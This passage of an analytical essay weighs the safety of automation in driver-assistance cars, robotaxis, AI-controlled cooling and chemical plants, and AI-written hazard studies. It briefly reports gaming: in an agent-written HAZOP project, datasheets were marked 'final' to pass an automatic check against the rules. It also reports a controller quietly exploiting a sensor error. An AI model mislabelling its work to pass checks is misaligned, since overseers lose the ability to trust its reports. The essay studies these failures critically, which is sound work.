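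Another critic, David Kaber, questioned whether the four-stage model was useful to designers. Christopher Wickens, who worked on both the model and the 2014 analysis, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), where he argues that a modified version of the trade-off can meet some of these concerns. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a general tendency across many tasks may not let an engineer predict what will happen in one control room, where training, displays and teamwork also matter.

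Studies of driving give some support to both. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that automation could improve drivers' awareness if they had a reason or an instruction to watch for things on the road, but that their awareness got worse if they turned to other tasks. Highly automated driving gives people far more opportunity to do other tasks than cruise control, which leaves them to steer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies of Level 2 cars found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not. How drivers use their spare attention seems to matter at least as much as how much of the driving the car does.

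### Tesla: drivers who are supposed to watch

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, and its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving, also turns at junctions and follows a route. Despite their names, both are Level 2 systems when a customer uses them, so the driver must watch constantly.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of the 956 crashes it reviewed, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little.

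Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the fix was good enough, partly because crashes continued after the update.

The best-known court case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

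Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because his foot on the accelerator overrode the car's speed control. McGee accepted responsibility but said he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 a jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla in 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

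The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It also describes an argument, made in a brief, that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Tesla may pay less even if the verdict stands. The company says a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs dispute this, according to Michigan Public (2025).

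The jury gave the driver most of the blame, but it also treated driver inattention as something a manufacturer can foresee and should design for. The verdict does not measure Autopilot's safety, because one crash cannot show how often such crashes happen.

Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, cars using the system ran a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

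In June 2026 NHTSA also began investigating a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance. His statement does not establish that the system was on or that it caused the crash.

These reports show that Level 2 software makes dangerous mistakes and that drivers do not always catch them, but not whether people crash more with the software than without it. To find that out, researchers would need the number of miles driven with and without the software, on similar roads and in similar conditions. They would also need to count the crashes the software prevented by catching something a human driver would have missed.

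### Waymo: nobody at the wheel

Waymo runs taxis at Level 4, with no driver on board whose attention could wander. The company publishes its driverless mileage, which allows comparison with human drivers.

The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is counting their crashes the same way. Driverless car companies have to report many minor bumps, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For example, an airbag deployment counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in the study passed this test.

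Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, which suggests that sudden, confusing stops were not causing many crashes.

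Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row means that Waymo had about three such crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. The company adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

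The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent reduction in crashes and Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for location may account for part of the gap. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

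Both analyses compare Waymo with human drivers as a whole, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is a reasonable way to estimate what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but it does not show that Waymo's software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the cities it covers get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

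It is also too early to compare deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three in 271 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

Waymo has recalled its software several times. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. That December it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. A software recall usually means an update rather than a trip to a garage, so Waymo can correct every car quickly. But the fault was also in every car, whereas one human driver's bad habit does not spread to other drivers overnight.

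### What the remote staff do

Waymo still employs people who help its cars on the road. When a car encounters something unusual, it can send a remote worker a request for information. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed, while the software keeps driving. Waymo says this arrangement has passed an independent audit and has helped it expand safely.

Unlike the Uber operator, remote workers respond to specific questions and do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours in case something happens. This arrangement probably uses human attention better, but it depends on the software recognising that it needs help. Uber's software would not have asked about Herzberg until it was too late, because for most of the time before the crash it did not predict a collision.

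The remote workers can also become overloaded. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. The workers could not answer quickly enough, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic. The workers could have managed such requests on an ordinary day, but the power cut caused many cars to need help at once.

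The published crash rates therefore measure the software and its human support together. They do not show how often the cars request help, or how safe the cars would be without it.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

A crash caused by automation depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and on how often someone fails to correct it. Suppose that three cars have the following records:

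| | Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share nobody corrects | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software, alert driver | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Good software, inattentive driver | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Excellent software, no driver | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 |

The second car makes a hundredth as many mistakes as the first but crashes twice as often, because its driver has stopped paying attention. The third has nobody to correct its mistakes and is still the safest. In this example, risk first rises and then falls as the human does less.

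An inattentive driver can still prevent crashes. The second car would crash ten times per million miles instead of twice if the company removed its driver without improving the software. So a company that finds its safety drivers are distracted should not conclude that it can do without them.

Severity should be measured separately from frequency, because a rare failure can be worse than many common ones. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Most human drivers would have realised someone was under the car. Pulling over is usually safe, but here it made her injuries worse.

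The consequences of a failure also depend on the machine's surroundings. A car in a city can often stop, but an aircraft cannot, and an industrial system that has moved from advising operators to controlling a process may not be able to. Knowing how much of a task a machine does is therefore not enough to predict how dangerous it is. MCAS did very little of the flying, but its failures were deadly because the pilots could not work out how to stop it in time.

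The evidence from cars contradicts the claim that risk must rise steadily with autonomy. Waymo's cars are more automated than Tesla's customer cars and have far lower injury rates than human drivers. This does not show that removing the driver made them safer, because Waymo and Tesla use different sensors, maps and software on different roads, and a company is likely to remove the driver only where its software already performs well. Tesla also runs a Robotaxi service. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was considering a petition claiming that these cars speed in school zones. The regulator put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

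A better test would compare the same software on the same roads with and without a person in the driver's seat. Waymo has driven both ways, and 25 of the 89 police-reportable crashes that IIHS attributed to it happened under human supervision. But the mileage it publishes covers only driverless trips, and other companies do not have to publish any. IIHS wants better national data on crashes and miles, because reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

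## Industrial plants: from advising operators to running the process

Many industrial processes change slowly enough to give people and backup systems several minutes to step in, whereas a driver may have only a second or two to correct a car's mistake. Plants have used automatic control for decades. An operator chooses a target, called a setpoint, such as a water temperature of 7°C, and a simple controller opens or closes a valve to hold it. In the past ten years, some companies have also used machine-learning systems to choose the setpoints, at first as advice to operators and later without their approval.

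### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs powerful cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learnt some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work.

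By 2018 the system was setting the equipment directly in several data centres. It repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures.
3. The system discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, and those whose effects it cannot predict with confidence.
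4. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks the settings against a second set of limits, then puts them into effect.

Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and it is removed from control automatically if it breaks a safety limit. Control of the cooling then passes gradually to conventional rules to avoid sudden changes.

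On the ten-level scale of automation, the system went from level four to about level seven, where the machine acts first and reports afterwards. The operators stopped judging individual settings and began deciding which settings the machine may use. The captain of an Aegis ship similarly sets the limits of the ship's combat system before a battle.

### What the savings figures measure

DeepMind said in 2016 that its recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent, and illustrated this with a day on which it turned them on and then off. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still repeats the figure, along with a 15 percent improvement in power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total power divided by the power its computers use. The 15 percent applied only to the overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. Google's average ratio at the time was about 1.12, so a 15 percent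 cut to the whole ratio would have taken it below 1, which is impossible. Cutting only the overhead by 15 percent lowers the ratio to about 1.10 and total electricity use by less than 2 percent.

Gamble and Gao report a 12 percent improvement under direct control at launch and about 30 percent nine months later. They measured the energy needed per unit of cooling and compared it with the data centres' performance before AI control. New equipment, different weather or a change in the servers' workload could also affect this comparison, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how they allowed for these factors.

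The 30 percent and the earlier 40 percent measure different things. Google had also deliberately confined the direct system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. We therefore can't tell whether the AI saved more by acting than by advising, but the operators' workload clearly changed.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a better test, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. With Trane, a building controls supplier, they used a similar system called BCOOLER to run the cooling plant at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

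BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building, and it kept to the comfort limits about as reliably as the conventional controller.

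These savings are relative to fixed rules, so they do not show whether BCOOLER would beat a skilled operator. The tests took place in the months between hot and cool weather. BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and demand was high, because equipment running near full capacity left little to optimise. However, engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the test, so the savings might be larger compared with the controller in an average building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the results but notes that they come from two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

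### What the building managers knew

The building managers could recognise a problem when they saw it but could not list every possible problem in advance, and no earlier controller had required them to. For the controller BCOOLER, they and the engineers eventually wrote down 59 limits on the settings it could choose and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards.

Software can always keep its settings within a permitted range. But BCOOLER could only predict whether the water would stay below a limit such as 45°F, because the temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

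One limit was that chillers, the machines that cool the water, should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. BCOOLER's learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not predict whether the remaining chillers would handle the load for two hours after one was switched off. For this decision, the team replaced the model with rules based on what experts considered safe.

Writing everything down caused its own problems. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted setting at all, in which case the conventional controller took over again. At other times they were too strict, and the engineers noticed that the conventional controller was doing sensible things that BCOOLER was not allowed to do. Some sensors used different units from the limits. (A limit of 45 degrees Fahrenheit gives no protection if the sensor reports in Celsius, because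 chilled water will never reach 45°C.)

The model also lacked knowledge that any cooling engineer has, such as that running two chillers wastes energy when demand is low but saves it when demand is high. The model could not learn this well from past data, because the old controller had nearly always used the same settings in the same conditions. Early versions of the model predicted energy use from the weather and demand, and ignored the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing a setting. The team discovered this by turning a few dozen facts that experts knew into tests and checking whether the model's predictions matched them.

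BCOOLER also learned, without being taught, to compensate for a sensor error. The temperature sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the pipe got water at 45°F. This saved energy, but it worked only while the chiller's sensor was wrong. If a technician corrected the sensor, the same setting would send out water at 47°F until the model adapted or one of the checks stopped it. The technician would have no reason to expect this, because the controller's reliance on the error was undocumented.

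A person had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control. Control went back automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could not find a permitted setting, and either company could also take it back by hand. After a manual shutdown, a person at Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

This arrangement suited BCOOLER because the limits and the fallback stayed the same while the controller kept changing. The team retrained it daily, so the controller running on Friday differed slightly from the one that had passed a test on Monday. In about 5 percent of its decisions, BCOOLER also deliberately tried promising settings whose effects were uncertain, to learn from them.

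### A chemical plant in Japan

At a synthetic-rubber company's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI took over from people rather than from conventional rules, as it had in the data centres and the two buildings. The plant has a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain or a sudden change in temperature disturbs the column, and conventional controllers could not keep it steady, so experienced operators had to adjust two valves by hand, day and night.

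Yokogawa (2022), the company that supplied the AI, describes how it prepared for the change. Engineers trained the AI on a simulation of the plant, then checked how it would have handled past problems. Next they ran it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Operators still entered the valve positions themselves at this stage. After these checks, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant kept its emergency shutdown system and its interlocks, which block unsafe actions regardless of the controller's output.

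The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and the staff say people can learn from watching it.

The plant formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after nearly a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40 percent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this covers only the steam used to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, not the whole plant's steam. The company also says that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but on a later interview page it says that a new version started after the shutdown. The discrepancy matters because a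 model that keeps working in a changed plant is much more impressive than one that engineers have revised.

The plant's fallback may be weaker than it looks. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if anything goes wrong, but normal operation of this column meant experienced people adjusting the valves by hand. The company's own production manager lists the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's difficulties. If operators' skills also fade, as Bainbridge predicted, the fallback will get worse. Staff rate the AI's reliability at 100 percent, which gives them little reason to practise manual control.

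Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has since put several AI agents from Yokogawa in direct control of a unit at its Fadhili gas plant. The unit uses a chemical called amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that, in initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* adds that power use fell by about 5 percent and that operators intervened much less often. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures. Fewer interventions may mean that the process is steadier, that operators have stopped looking for problems, or both.

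### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Keeping people in charge of every action can also lead to accidents. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disrupted the refinery that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to bring it back under control. A valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare, and one of the pipes broke.

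The two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator. Under a common industry standard, more than ten alarms per operator in ten minutes is an alarm flood. If the two shared the alarms equally, each had about 125 per ten minutes.

Alarm floods happen because engineers usually add alarms one at a time, each for a good reason. In a connected plant, a stuck valve raises the level in one vessel, cuts the flow to the next, and changes pressures and temperatures further along. Each of these changes correctly sets off its own alarm, but so many alarms together make the cause hard to find.

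HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes, including an excessive number of alarms, displays that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. The operators kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Better alarms might have helped them realise this sooner, but the refinery would still have had a faulty valve and an unsafe modification.

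The machines at Milford Haven were near the bottom of the scale of automation, because they mostly supplied information and people made the decisions. They still made good judgement almost impossible. Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. Automatic shutdown might have prevented the explosion, but shutting down a refinery unit is neither simple nor cheap.

### Can better alarms or AI advice help?

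*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested several remedies in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had ordinary alarms and a second had prioritised alarms. A third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave a short list of steps.

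All participants faced three emergencies. Two involved pressure in a tank and set off few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault caused an alarm flood, and for 18 minutes the participants had to keep a reactor from overheating.

Prioritised alarms made little difference in the two simpler emergencies, but in the flood they reduced the number of people who let the reactor overheat. The AI helped people react and recover faster in the simpler emergencies, but brought no clear improvement in the flood, where they needed help most.

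I would be cautious about both results if they stood alone, since each group had only about 22 people.

With groups that small, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of the AI in the flood. Amazu and colleagues also compared the first two groups on about 30 measures, so one or two apparent differences would turn up by chance. Experienced operators, who know their plant far better than students know a simulator, might respond differently to all these aids.

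### When is direct control tolerable?

Direct control seems to have worked in cooling systems and the distillation column partly because mistakes there take effect slowly and do little damage. The table compares these cases with MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX crashes.

| | Cooling systems | Distillation column | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a mistake | Usually minutes | Usually minutes | Seconds |
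| Likely cost of a poor action | Wasted energy, warm rooms or servers | Wasted steam, substandard product | Loss of the aircraft |
| Limits on the machine | Permitted settings, written with operators | Control of two valves | A limit on each movement, but not on repeated ones |
| Separate protection | Local control system | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | None that worked without the pilots |
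| Fallback | Conventional controller | Operators adjusting valves | Pilots trimming by hand |

Limits on settings help only if someone has considered the combined effect of successive changes. Each movement of MCAS was within its limit, but two in a row could overpower the pilots. A series of small, permitted changes could likewise cause problems in a cooling system, which is why BCOOLER also had limits on the results.

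A safety check has to be independent of the controller, because a false reading from a shared sensor will affect both. At Milford Haven, for example, a second program that relied on the control system's record of the valve would also have treated it as open. Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants therefore often have their own sensors and valves.

Being able to undo an action matters as much as having time to undo it. Operators can let a building's controller experiment in 5 percent of its decisions, because a poor choice wastes only a little electricity and the controller chooses again five minutes later. They should not allow such experiments where a mistake could burst a vessel.

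### Rare failures

None of these trials ran long enough to show that serious accidents are rare. Yokogawa's AI ran for 840 hours in its first trial. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, a standard statistical rule would give us 95 percent confidence only that failures happen less often than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without trouble would still be compatible with three failures a year. Showing from experience alone that a plant would have at most one serious accident in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years of accident-free operation.

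Plants therefore rely on protection that works even if the controller fails. If an AI drives a process into a dangerous state once a year, and the shutdown system fails to respond once in 1,000 times, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years. If the AI did this every month, the same shutdown system would allow an accident about once in 83 years. How often the protection is needed is therefore a useful early warning, and a plant can measure it within months. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how often control went back to the conventional rules, and Yokogawa says only that it observed no problems.

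The published cases are also likely to be the successful ones, since companies seldom announce failed trials. Nobody has reported testing how well the operators at these sites can still run the process themselves. A plant could easily do this by having them run the column in a simulator once a year and comparing their results from year to year.

An interlock, like a simulator exercise, covers only failures that someone has imagined. To design one for the failure at Milford Haven, someone would have had to consider the storm, the stuck valve and the modified pipework together. Engineers use hazard studies to identify such combinations before they happen, and they have begun to use AI for that too.

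## Safety engineers using AI to find hazards

A hazard study is an organised attempt to find how a system could hurt someone before anybody builds or changes it. Chemical companies mostly use a method called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team of designers, operators and safety specialists goes through the drawings one section at a time. For each section, they combine a quantity such as flow, pressure or temperature with a guideword such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" to describe a possible deviation, then ask what could cause it and what would follow.

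Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used a simple water heater to test whether ChatGPT could help with work of this kind. A controller switches a heating element on and off according to a thermometer, and the danger is that water leaves the tank hotter than 90°C. A HAZOP team might write this entry for it:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Hot-water tank |
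| Deviation | More temperature: water leaves the tank above 90°C |
| Possible cause | The thermometer reads too low, so the controller keeps the heater on |
| Consequence | Hot water scalds someone |
| Existing safeguard | None, because the controller relies on the same thermometer |
| Proposed action | Fit a separate thermostat that cuts the power to the heater |

To write a hazard analysis entry for a thermometer, someone has to know that it can read low as well as stop working, and notice that the controller cannot detect the fault. A large plant needs hundreds or thousands of such entries.

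### Why nobody can check that the list is complete

Anyone who knows about heaters can check whether the entry above is right, but missing entries are much harder to spot. If the team didn't consider that a plumber could drain the tank with the heater on, nothing in the finished table would reveal the gap. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that a missing hazard may be discovered only through an accident, often years after the designers made their decisions.

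Hazard analysis has no single correct answer either. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system. The right rating for a hazard also depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but could be critical in the home of someone with dementia.

Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, there are about 50 in total, and since the two lists together contain 46, about four are missing. But this assumes that a hazard missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. A hazard that nobody in the industry has thought of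 will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

### What language models find

Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of the heater. They took the questions from Leveson's STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts ask what happens if a command comes too early, too late or not at all. They found something correct and useful in 64 percent of the answers and something wrong in 59 percent. As they made the heater more complicated, the share of the text that was wrong rose from 11 to 36 percent.

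Some correct answers contained errors. The researchers asked whether opening the inlet valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the temperature. Incoming water usually cools the tank, so an engineer who believed the explanation might overlook the danger of a valve that fails to open.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA, on an automatic emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. Given the whole task at once, ChatGPT found some new dangers but missed some that human experts had already published. Prompted one step at a time, it found all the dangers on the experts' lists and some new ones. It added the most when experts studied each answer before choosing the next question. The experts' extra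 work may explain part of that gain, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group of experts who spent the same hours without ChatGPT.

A prompt that spelled out the elements of an unsafe command also raised the share of answers that were correct by six percentage points over a general prompt, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command. The detailed prompt may therefore be worse for hazard work, because a reviewer who deletes the wrong answers still won't see the hazards that were left out.

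*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on one plant diagram. All four wrote worksheets that scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid. (Siddique cites these figures but credits them to a different team.) The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check a gauge, which work only if somebody does the right thing in time.

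Other tests had similar results. Siddique reports that experts in a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two kinds of analysis alone and found weaknesses in both.

The largest test of newer AI models is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases that safety engineers had analysed for real car projects. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. In every case the motor delivers power that the driver did not ask for, but the traffic, weather and speeds differ. The models had to describe what could happen, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the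 harm. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety class, which determines how strict the engineering must be.

The models nearly always identified correctly who was at risk. But the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the harm would happen. That score is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models generally do well at describing hazardous events. GPT-5.5 chose the right safety class in 41.5 percent of cases. On a measure that weights rare and common classes equally, it scored 0.261 out of 1, the highest of the nine models.

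Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them miss more of the cases that needed special safety measures. The share of these cases that they rated as needing none rose from 15 to 41 percent. They were weakest at judging whether people could avoid the harm, which is what Boeing misjudged about MCAS.

The engineers' own ratings are a less certain standard than their rate of agreement suggests. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time, but they may have agreed partly because both were checking the same existing ratings.

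None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so their results probably understate what AI can now do. The GPT-3 results are mainly of historical interest.

AI agents can already write whole hazard studies. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an agent wrote a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of an ammonia plant, listing 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. Every entry is labelled "proposed", and no HAZOP team has met to review them. Such labels help only if they are accurate, and in the same project a reviewer found equipment datasheets labelled "final" to pass an automatic check, although the rules said they should remain drafts until somebody had checked them.

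### The case for AI

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that a checker can be useful without being very good. The paper replies to researchers who had called language models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. Suppose a scientist notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI notices 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 6 percent of hazards get past both (20 percent of 30 percent), so together they catch 94 percent. On a night shift, when the scientist might notice only half, they would still catch 85 percent.

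Nobody has measured these gains, and they shrink if the scientist and the AI tend to miss the same things. In the worst case, the AI misses everything the scientist misses and the pair stays at 80 percent. Some overlap seems likely, because models learn from what people have written. Qi and colleagues nevertheless expect people and models to complement each other. A model's training data includes risks described in standards and journals that a busy team may forget, while the team knows what is specific to its own system.

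AI also appeals to safety engineers because it could save time and money. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes expert workshops and repeated reviews as a bottleneck for complex systems. The cheapest model that Lee and colleagues tested produced a worksheet for about one cent, though someone then has to find the valid scenarios in it. Siddique reports that some vendors promise to cut certification work by 60 to 80 percent.

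Cheap AI studies may be most valuable where no team would otherwise have met to look for hazards. At Milford Haven, nobody had assessed the consequences of a modification that contributed to the explosion. AI studies of every small modification could be much worse than an expert team's and still be better than no study. Engineers could also repeat the studies whenever conditions change, which would help them notice assumptions that no longer hold.

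Supporters also expect AI to be more consistent than people because it does not get tired, but the software around the model can introduce inconsistencies. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and lists dangers such as unlogged calls to the model, rules that change between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the results.

### How an AI draft could narrow the search

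Radpour's calculation assumes that people search as hard with AI as they do without it. Siddique thinks they do not, and uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI's draft narrows an engineer's thinking.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85 of them, and an AI's draft lists 65. If the engineer searched as well as ever, they would find 85 percent of the remaining 35, or about 30, and the final list would contain 95. Siddique reduces those 30 in four steps:

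| Effect of the draft | Factor | Extra hazards the engineer still finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.8 |
| It suggests which kinds of hazard count, so other kinds are harder to think of | 0.8 | 23.8 |
| The engineer spends 70 percent of the effort checking the AI's entries and 30 percent searching for new ones | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| The engineer doubts hazards that the AI did not list, and drops some | 0.7 | 5.0 |
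| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The final list contains 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. For a single reviewer, the formula is

Q = A + (1 − A) × f × H

where Q is the share of hazards on the final list, A is the share that the AI finds, H is the share that the engineer finds alone, and f is the four factors multiplied together, or about 0.10.

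Radpour's 94 percent comes from the same formula with f equal to 1. Radpour and Siddique therefore disagree only about f, the share of their own ability that people keep when they review a draft. With Siddique's values for A and H, the draft does harm if engineers keep less than about two-thirds of their ability.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
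| The AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 0.68 |
| Engineers and the AI make separate lists, which a lead engineer merges | 0.88 |
| Engineers do the analysis, and the AI only formats it and checks references to standards | 0.84 |
| An engineer makes a list first, then the AI looks for gaps | 0.90 |

In the last arrangement, the engineer searches before any draft exists, so a draft cannot reduce the 85 hazards they find. The AI could find 65 percent of the remaining 15. Siddique reduces this number by 30 percent because the engineer's list also influences the AI, then reduces the result by another 30 percent because the engineer rejects some of the AI's suggestions. That leaves about five additional hazards, for a total of about 90.

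### Do the numbers hold up?

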